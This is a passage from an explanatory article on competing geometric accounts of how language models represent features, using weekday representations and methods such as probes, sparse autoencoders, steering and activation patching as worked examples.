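# How to Decide Between Rival Geometric Theories of Neural Network Representations

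## What a geometric theory of representation claims, and the evidence used to test it

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes with them until it produces an output. A geometric theory of representation tries to explain how these lists carry meaning by treating each one as a point in a space of many dimensions and describing where the points for different inputs lie. There are several rival theories in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Much of the recent debate is about language models, and a good part of it concerns how they represent the seven days of the week.

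### Activations, layers and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first gives each token a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of the weekday work. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer adds two things to it: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) contributes the result of a calculation on that token's list alone. Leaving aside some rescaling inside each step, the list $h$ at one token changes from layer to layer like this:

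$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts this total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

The list of numbers at one layer and one token is an activation, and each activation is a single point in a vector space called activation space. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, contrasts two old views of how networks represent concepts. On the local view, each neuron, meaning one number in the list, stands for one concept, while on the distributed view every neuron helps encode many concepts. Some neurons do line up with a recognisable concept, but many do not. If information is spread over the whole list, it makes sense to study directions, distances and shapes in activation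 space rather than individual numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as which day a token names. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which popularized the weekday example, defines a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function from some subset of inputs to points in $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$. The feature is active on that subset. Under this definition, "day of the week" could be one two-dimensional feature that sends the days to seven points in a plane, or seven one-dimensional features, each on for one day and off otherwise. Choosing the function therefore already favors one account over another. For a related reason, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once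 it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset. The same surely applies to claims about circles and regions.

"Represents" also needs a careful definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three conditions from the philosophy of mind for when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. For example, if the text reads "Monday" but the activation sits where Thursday's normally sits, and the network answers as if it had read "Thursday", it is natural to call that a misrepresentation. If nothing downstream depended on where the activation sat, the activation would carry information about the day but, by these conditions, would not represent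 it.

### Four accounts of one week

On the linear account, "Monday" has its own direction in activation space (or the seven days share a flat subspace), and the activation at that token is the sum of this component and the components for everything else represented there. On the manifold account, the days lie along a closed curve in calendar order, and position on the curve represents which day it is. On the onion account, some facts about a weekday, such as its place in a list of days that the network must repeat, are encoded in a vector's length, not its direction. On the region account, "Monday" is a region of activation space, for instance a flat-sided cell (a polytope) on which the network acts as a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

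These accounts are less mutually exclusive than they sound. The circle that represents the days of the week lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues call it linear in one sense (it fits in a low-dimensional linear subspace) and non-linear in another (the subspace has more than one dimension). Some disputes between the accounts are about words. Knowing what each kind of evidence can establish helps identify the disputes that are not.

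### Evidence from looking

The weakest kind of evidence is a pattern in a projection. Researchers can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly, so they usually reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Researchers can then plot the first two or three components, but the plot omits variation along the others.

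In plots of weekday representations, the seven days appear around a circle in calendar order. But a plot depends on which inputs the analyst used and which components they kept. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days. The first component mostly tracked the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. A plot of only the first two would have shown the ring roughly edge-on. In Engels and colleagues' plots, too, the clearest circles were usually in the second and third components.

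A projection can show that a set of activations has a certain arrangement along certain directions, but not that the arrangement matters to the network or that anything lies between the points. With seven days, for example, there are only seven average positions, and the analyst drew the smooth ring through them.

A probe asks a more definite question. It is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. Engels and colleagues trained a circular one. They numbered the days with $\alpha$, reduced each activation $x_j$ to its top five principal components with a matrix $W$, and fitted a linear map $P$ from those five numbers to a plane by minimising

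$$\sum_j \left\| P W x_j - \left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7}\right] \right\|^2 .$$

If such a probe works on prompts outside its training set, a simple read-out can recover the day at that layer. This is stronger evidence than a picture, because a held-out test can fail. But the researcher chose the circle in the formula as the target. A straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six, so seven ordinary linear probes, one per day, would also succeed on the same seven points. Success with either target therefore does not distinguish the linear account from the manifold account. It also does not show that the network reads the day off in this way, or at all.

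Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take away the labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It computes $\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)$, where $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active dictionary entries}),$$

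in practice with a smoother penalty in place of the count. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them.

Evidence from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is arguably stronger than evidence from a probe, because the researcher does not name the feature beforehand and the dictionary has to account for the whole activation, not one property of it. When Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary entries of GPT-2 SAEs by similarity, one group reconstructed the circle of weekdays, although no one had specified weekdays in advance. However, an SAE can only build activations out of directions, so a curved feature has to appear as a cluster of many neighbouring entries. Good reconstruction shows that a sparse sum of directions fits the SAE's training data, but not whether a different dictionary would fit equally well.

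### Evidence from intervening

These methods all measure association. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues place probes and SAEs at the bottom, and PCA belongs there by the same reasoning. Their worked example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the layer changes how often the model refuses, then the layer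 matters under the conditions of the test, though it still may not be *the* refusal mechanism. The step from the SAE to the first intervention is therefore much bigger than the steps before it, because it moves up a rung.

Steering is the more familiar intervention. It means changing a network's behaviour by moving its activations along a chosen path, and the choice of path carries a geometric assumption. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations for two days. The usual method moves in a straight line,

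$$\pi(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

which is the obvious choice if features are directions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared it with a path along a smooth curve that they had fitted through the seven days. They write the curve as a function $s(u)$ of one coordinate $u$ and interpolate that coordinate:

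$$\pi(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, 50 steps along the curve moved the output probability through the days in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight path, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

This is causal evidence that the path makes a difference. Its weakness is that the researcher creates the intermediate states, which the network may never produce on ordinary text. The layer also matters. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, near the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output changed in steps instead of smoothly.

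In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a source prompt, copies all or part of an activation, pastes it into the same place during a run on a base prompt, and lets the computation continue. The pasted values come from the network itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to make them up. A hypothesis about what that place stores predicts what the output should be.

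In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) test a network on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the base prompt asks for the day five days after Thursday (Tuesday), and the source prompt asks for the day two days after Monday (Wednesday). They hypothesize that at layer 15 the activation at the last token already holds the number of days to add, but not yet the starting day. If so, replacing the base prompt's activation with the source's should change "five" to "two" and leave "Thursday" alone, and the network should output Saturday. Saturday is the answer to neither prompt, so the network could hardly produce it by copying one of the two answers. The output matched the prediction for 81% of 4,096 pairs of prompts.

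That percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesised algorithm's output under the same swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the algorithm's output after the swap the counterfactual label. If base and source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. The test is much harder when the prompts differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps come out wrong. It therefore reaches its correct answers by some means other than the algorithm under test.

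Researchers can also swap part of an activation. Feucht and colleagues learned a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors and replaced only the part of the base activation inside the subspace that those columns span:

$$h = h_{\text{base}} + R\,(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h_{\text{base}}).$$

$R$ is part of an alignment map, a learned, invertible change of coordinates that specifies where in the activation a hypothesised variable is located. Just before the MLP of layer 18, an eight-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation was enough to swap the number of days with 98.5% accuracy on held-out pairs, and another eight-dimensional subspace was enough to swap the starting day with 98.7% accuracy.

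Those scores support only limited claims about geometry. They locate a variable in a flat eight-dimensional subspace, but the method can only return flat subspaces. The swap would succeed whether the values within that subspace lay on a line, around a circle or in seven separate clumps.

High accuracy also has limits as causal evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, illustrates how a successful patch can affect the output through a route the network does not normally use. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that changing one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would persist if something else changed too. They then tested joint changes on one connection in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small. The downstream component's effect shifted by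 a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so changing components one at a time need not produce a large error in practice. However, the test covered only one connection in a small model, and they treat the result as exploratory.

### Three questions that look like one

The question "What is the geometry of weekdays in this network?" can mean at least three things, and papers that seem to contradict each other sometimes address different meanings.

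It can be a question about the shape of the activations. Projections, probes and SAEs provide direct evidence about this. There is little doubt that the seven averages lie roughly on a circle, but whether anything fills the arcs between them is contested.

A geometric theory can also be a claim about the shape a network uses when it computes. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between the formation of a representation and its use, and only interventions can test use. Finding a shape in a network doesn't show that the network computes with it. Engels and colleagues found a clean circle of weekdays in GPT-2, yet the model solved 8 of their 49 weekday sums, about as many as it would by guessing among the seven days. Llama-3.1-8B has the circle and can do the sums, but Feucht and colleagues conclude that it adds in ordinary base 10 and then converts the total back into a day.

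It can also mean which description is most useful to people, a question that does not reduce to the other two. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it errs. A more complicated algorithm that includes the error would match the network perfectly, but the simple one may explain more and predict better, and the error counts as an error only by the simple algorithm's standard. Some researchers go further and judge a description by how well it does on a measurable task, whatever the underlying mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a proxy does not by itself show when it will carry over to new conditions. A straight direction that reliably flags "Tuesday" may be all that a monitor needs, even if the days lie on a curve, but its user would still want to know on which inputs it stops working.

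## The linear account: features as directions

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in activation space, so much of interpretability research takes the linear account for granted. Its usual statement is an equation. For an input $x$, the activation is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is a fixed vector for feature $i$ and the number $z_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. On the token "Monday" in a football report, the sum might include a vector for the weekday, another for the topic and another for the capital letter. Nearly all the other $z_i$ would be zero, a property that researchers call sparsity.

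The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the hypothesis, points out that only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. For example, whether a sentence is sarcastic is not a linear function of its words, but the hypothesis holds that once a network has worked this out, it records the answer by adding a multiple of one vector. The paper also notes that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, a point that is central to a good part of the later dispute.

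### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Under the proposed solution, called superposition, the network uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between features.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. A network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is on, the network recovers its value exactly. If both are on, they partly cancel and both readings are wrong. But if each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on for only one input in 10,000.

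Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks find such arrangements in training. They made up $n$ features, each of them zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a network to squeeze them through $m$ dimensions and rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

With 20 features of unequal importance, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

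How many features could fit? Suppose a probe reads feature $i$ with a vector $b_i$, scaled so that $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$. The reading is

$$\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle = z_i(x) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j(x)\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle ,$$

and the second term is the interference. If at most $k$ features are on at once, each with strength at most 1, and every overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, the error stays below $\epsilon$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a number of dimensions on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough for $m$ features, and that no scheme with linear probes can do much better. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the decoder may be non-linear, older results on compressed sensing bring the requirement down to the order of $k\log(m/k)$.

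The gap between those two figures shows that the linear account contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first, which Garg and colleagues call linear representation, is that the activation is a weighted sum of directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover each weight. The first can be true without the second. Their result also shows that each feature's direction must overlap little with *other features' probes*. The directions themselves don't have to be nearly perpendicular, although people commonly assume that unrelated features' directions must be. In one of their examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are far from perpendicular, yet both probes recover their weights perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

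### Why expect directions at all?

The main argument for linear features is that networks can use them efficiently. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a more tangled format could take several layers to unpack. Elhage and colleagues accept that non-linear formats are possible but expect them to be inefficient. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mentions as a further reason that transformers keep rescaling their activations, which preserves directions better than lengths. These efficiency arguments give a reason to expect many linear features, but they don't rule out cases where another format happens to be efficient.

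At the last layer there is something firmer. A language model computes the probability of the next token $y$ after a context $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. It follows that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

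This is an identity, so it holds for any two tokens in any model with this kind of output layer, even an untrained one. In this sense the last layer must be linear. But the identity does not guarantee that $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ points the same way as $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$. There is one direction for gender, rather than a separate one for each pair of words, only if it does.

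### The theorems about the last layer

In a talk, Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described giving up on whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings in use:

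- **Subspace:** the differences between matched pairs, such as king/queen and man/woman, all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe gives the probability that the concept has a certain value.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes this concept and leaves others alone.

They then proved that the first leads to the other two. If the output vectors of all matched pairs differ along one direction $\bar\gamma_W$, that direction works as a probe for the log-odds of the concept, which follows almost immediately from the identity above. If contexts that differ only in the concept also share a direction $\bar\lambda_W$, then adding a multiple of $\bar\lambda_W$ raises the odds of the concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it.

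So each concept has two directions, one among the output vectors and one among the contexts, and relating them requires a way of measuring angles. Training does not supply one. Multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the transpose of its inverse, and all the model's probabilities stay the same while the angles between concepts change. Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles) under which independently variable concepts are perpendicular. Under some assumptions about how concepts are spread over the vocabulary, one such rule is

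$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v ,$$

with $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ the covariance of the output vectors across all tokens. They call it a causal inner product, and it turns the probing direction and the steering direction into the same vector. It is one member of a whole class, and they say they have no principle for preferring it. Still, it suggests a second reason why unrelated features might fail to look perpendicular. On the superposition story there isn't enough room, while on this one the researcher may simply be measuring angles with the wrong ruler.

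Their tests used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts, mostly grammatical contrasts and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the matched word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction, which came from single words, also separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. later extended the definitions to concepts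 with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested them on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

These theorems describe what follows from a shared direction, but not why there should be one. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the shared direction from training. In their model of language, hidden yes-or-no concepts produce the text. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Each full set of answers corresponds to one token.

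The first result covers contexts that don't determine the value of a concept. If the model's odds for that concept are the same whatever the values of the other concepts, then the difference vectors of all its matched pairs have the same inner product with every such context. The vectors must therefore be parallel, at least within the space those contexts span. The condition on the odds is strict, but it holds, for example, when the concepts are independent. The second result covers contexts that do determine the concept's value. Tokens with the wrong value should then have probability zero, and the exponential formula can approach zero only if the difference vectors keep growing. The difference vector of every matched pair has to separate the same two contexts, and gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates them with the widest margin, so the vectors end up aligned.

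In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was at least 0.97. LLaMA-2 showed the predicted pattern, but with lower values. However, the second theorem covers a simplified part of the training problem, and the paper's model looks up each context's vector in a table instead of computing it with a transformer.

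Both sets of theorems also start from the output formula, which applies only to the activation just before the output matrix. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues note that this fits poorly with experiments, because linear structure is usually clearest in the middle of the network and several of the known non-linear representations are at the end. One broad study of traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness found that probes and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers.

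Some newer theory does reach hidden layers. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a small linear network exactly, for data with two binary concepts, shape and colour. They take the vector from red circle to red square and the vector from blue circle to blue square, and track the cosine $\alpha$ between them. At the end of training it is

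$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}} .$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how much of the variation in the inputs belongs to particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.6. Since $\alpha_\infty$ reaches 1 only when one of them is zero, directions are shared to a degree that depends partly on the data. In their theory, greater depth improves the alignment, while passing activations through a non-linearity weakens it. They also found this weakening in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. The lower $\alpha$ is, the more errors a shape probe makes on blue objects if it was trained only on red ones.

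### Strong, weak and multidimensional versions

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) separates two versions of the claim that features are directions. The weak linear representation hypothesis holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong one holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative, and later wished the post had been more confident that the strong version was wrong. Braun calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The usual counterexamples are circular representations, such as those of the days of the week, and the "onion" codes that some recurrent networks use for position in a sequence.

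Whether a circle is a counterexample depends on the meaning of "linear". Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, has argued that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. On this reading, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes how intensely the feature is present. A weekday circle in its own plane, added to the network's other features, meets both conditions. An onion code fails the second, because a longer vector there means a different value rather than more of the same one. Olah's reading could therefore still be proved false, but it no longer restricts the shape a feature has within its own subspace, which is the subject of the manifold account.

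The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Braun lists properties that a feature direction might have, ranging from weak (the feature correlates with the projection in some contexts) to strong (the direction is the same in every context and language, a larger projection means more of the feature, and moving along the direction changes nothing else). Many published cases show only the weak properties. This range of meanings helps explain why *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of claims rather than a single one.

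### The evidence, case by case

Lee and colleagues gathered the published cases into a table. It has twelve entries in which researchers found a linear representation, five in which they found some other form, and one in which they found nothing linear for a certain class of relations. This is a selection:

| What researchers found | Feature | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
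| Direction | Latitude and longitude of places, release dates of books | LLaMA-2, Pythia |
| Direction | Liberal or conservative perspective | LLaMA-2, Mistral, Vicuna |
| Linear map | Relations whose terms often occur together (country and capital) | GPT-J, OLMo |
| Nothing linear | Relations whose terms seldom do (company and chief executive) | GPT-J, OLMo |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral |
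| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA-3 |
| Concentric layers | Position of a token | GRU (a recurrent network) |

Counting the rows is a poor way to judge the linear account, because researchers chose which features to study and mostly used linear tools. The two rows on relations are the most informative because they come from one study and suggest a condition for linearity, namely how often the two terms appear together in the training data. This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency is the cause.

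The oldest evidence for the linear account depends heavily on the test set. Word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, became famous in 2013 for solving analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". According to Lee and colleagues, a popular set of embeddings called GloVe got 75% of such analogies right on the usual test, but less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016 with a wider range of relations. The usual test happened to contain many of the relations that the embeddings handle well.

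Park and colleagues later took 22 of their 27 concepts from BATS and succeeded on nearly all of them. Their use of a different model may be part of the reason, but their standard was also easier. An analogy counts as correct only if the arithmetic lands closer to the right word than to any other word in the vocabulary, whereas Park and colleagues tested whether matched pairs line up better than random pairs. A relation can pass that test easily and still be too imprecise for the arithmetic to land closest to "queen".

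### Othello: discovery or rescue?

The best-known case in the table is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to read off whether each stone was black or white. Lee and colleagues report that these probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which on its own would suggest a non-linear code. When the stones were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%.

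The difference arises because a stone's colour depends on the "exclusive or" of two facts, whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. No linear classifier can compute an exclusive or from its two inputs. If the network stores who owns each stone, a linear probe can therefore recover little about colour, even though the network holds all the information needed to determine it.

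A sceptic will say that the hypothesis failed and the researchers changed the feature until it passed. The worry is fair, because researchers with enough freedom to redefine the feature can always make the hypothesis pass. They can define a feature as whatever the projection onto some direction measures, which makes it linear by construction.

The Othello redefinition is much better than that. The new labels, "mine" and "yours", are as simple as the old ones, and they make sense without any reference to activations. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves gains little from tracking colour itself. The new labels also led to a test that could have failed. Nanda and colleagues reported that they could change the network's predicted moves by pushing activations along the new directions, which a lucky relabelling would not explain. It seems right to call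 this a discovery about the Othello network. It is weaker support for the linear account in general, because nobody had said beforehand how many redefinitions were allowed. If "mine" and "yours" had failed too, researchers might well have tried a third set of labels.

### Can the weak version be wrong?

Lee and colleagues extend this worry to most papers in the literature, which they argue rely on the weak hypothesis. They say this hypothesis can hardly be falsified. If someone shows that a feature is non-linear, defenders can reply that the hypothesis covers only some features, and that this was never one of them.

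The charge is logically correct, because "some features are directions" is an existence claim, which one good example proves and no number of counterexamples can refute. The Othello network is such an example, so the weak version is true. Smith meant little more by "well supported" than that one can often find a network representing something with a linear direction, which is fairly uncontroversial. But the weak version doesn't justify using a linear method on a new feature in a new layer of a new model, because it gives no reason to think that the new feature is linear. Papers commonly cite it for this purpose. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and the largest group in their classification uses it to justify a method.

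They regard the strong version as easy to falsify, which is arguably too generous. It is a claim about all the features a network uses, and no one has an independent list of those. As with the weak version, a defender can save it by redefining its terms. For the weekday circle, this could mean saying that the real features are seven separate days, or adopting Olah's reading and calling the circle linear.

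The repair that Lee and colleagues propose is to fix their four requirements in advance (model $M$, layer $l$, feature and input distribution $\mathcal{D}$) and build them into a definition. The feature comes with a correct value $y_f(x)$ for each input, a measure of error $\ell_f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It is linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

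A second clause, on use, requires a specified intervention on the representation to change the output as the hypothesis predicts. Applied to the Othello model with a tolerance of, say, 5%, the definition yields two separate claims about the fourth layer. The "black or white" claim is false, and the "mine or yours" claim is true. The first claim remains false even though the second is true, so there is no need to ask whether the second result rescues the linear account.

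This definition is a clear improvement and would have prevented much confusion. But its first clause requires only that a linear probe can read the feature. That tests what Garg and colleagues call accessibility and leaves out the claim that the activation is a sum. The circular weekday probe of Engels and colleagues is a linear map, so it meets the requirement, and a perfect circle of days counts as linearly represented. In practice, the definition also needs plenty of held-out data, since a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 points in general position. It also gives up generality, because a result for one model and layer doesn't carry over to the next model, where people want to use the hypothesis.

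In the discussion of the 2024 post, Smith agreed that it is hard to devise experiments that test the general hypothesis in isolation, and suggested making them a research priority. The most serious attempt so far to make a general version testable is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). They assume the strong version, that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from one fixed dictionary. They name no features, so there are none to redefine. From this assumption they prove that the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the same activations exactly must, for some inputs, use at least twice as many entries. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole dictionary should still recover its most common entries.

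If this is right, many entries in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share entries. Both predictions conflict with the usual view that SAE features are unstable and split into finer ones as the SAE grows. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. A third prediction, that large enough SAEs recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes, also held in tests on spelling, geography and species.

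The results support the linear account, and the theory made predictions that could have failed. But they are limited evidence about geometry for two reasons. First, the uniqueness proof assumes that features occur in every possible combination. A single token cannot name both Monday and Tuesday, though a whole text can, so the assumption suits embeddings of whole texts better than the token-level activations in which researchers found the weekday circle. Second, the predictions are loose because the proofs leave their constants unspecified. The 70% figure fits the prediction that "many" features should persist, but the theory does not specify what percentage would have been too low.

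## The manifold account: features as curved sets of values

On Olah's reading, a linear feature can take any shape inside its own subspace. According to the manifold account, that shape is a curve or surface when a property has many values that change gradually from one to the next, such as dates, colours or temperatures. Each position on the curve or surface represents a value.

In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space up close. A small piece of a circle looks like a line, and a small piece of a sphere looks like a plane. A manifold's dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, so a circle is one-dimensional even though it needs a plane to lie in. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, for the curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*,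 Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this usage "partly convention" and partly hope. They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations satisfy it.

### A sum of curves

Bhalla and colleagues write the account as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

$S$ is the small set of features present in the input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of values that feature $i$ can take, $m_i$ is the feature's value on this input, and $f_i$ maps that value to a point in activation space. For "Monday", the weekday term is a point on a curve instead of a multiple of one vector.

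If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction $a_i$, then $f_i(m_i) = z_i a_i$ for some number $z_i \ge 0$, and the formula becomes the linear account's weighted sum of directions. The manifold account therefore keeps addition and superposition and relaxes only the shape of each term. Curves span more dimensions than rays do. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but spans two dimensions. Superposition occurs once the spans of all the manifolds add up to more dimensions than the activation has.

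A single feature can combine both kinds of structure. In the weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, the first principal component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, and the next two contained the circle. They suggest thinking of the shape as a cone, where distance from the tip gives the intensity and the angle gives the day.

### When is a plane more than two lines?

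If a feature may have any shape, someone needs to say when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional ones side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

that meet at least one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. Or the feature may be a mixture,

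$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

where the two terms never overlap. Here $b$ is exactly zero on a fraction $w$ of the inputs, and only $a$ varies on them. Breeds of dog would fit this description if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time.

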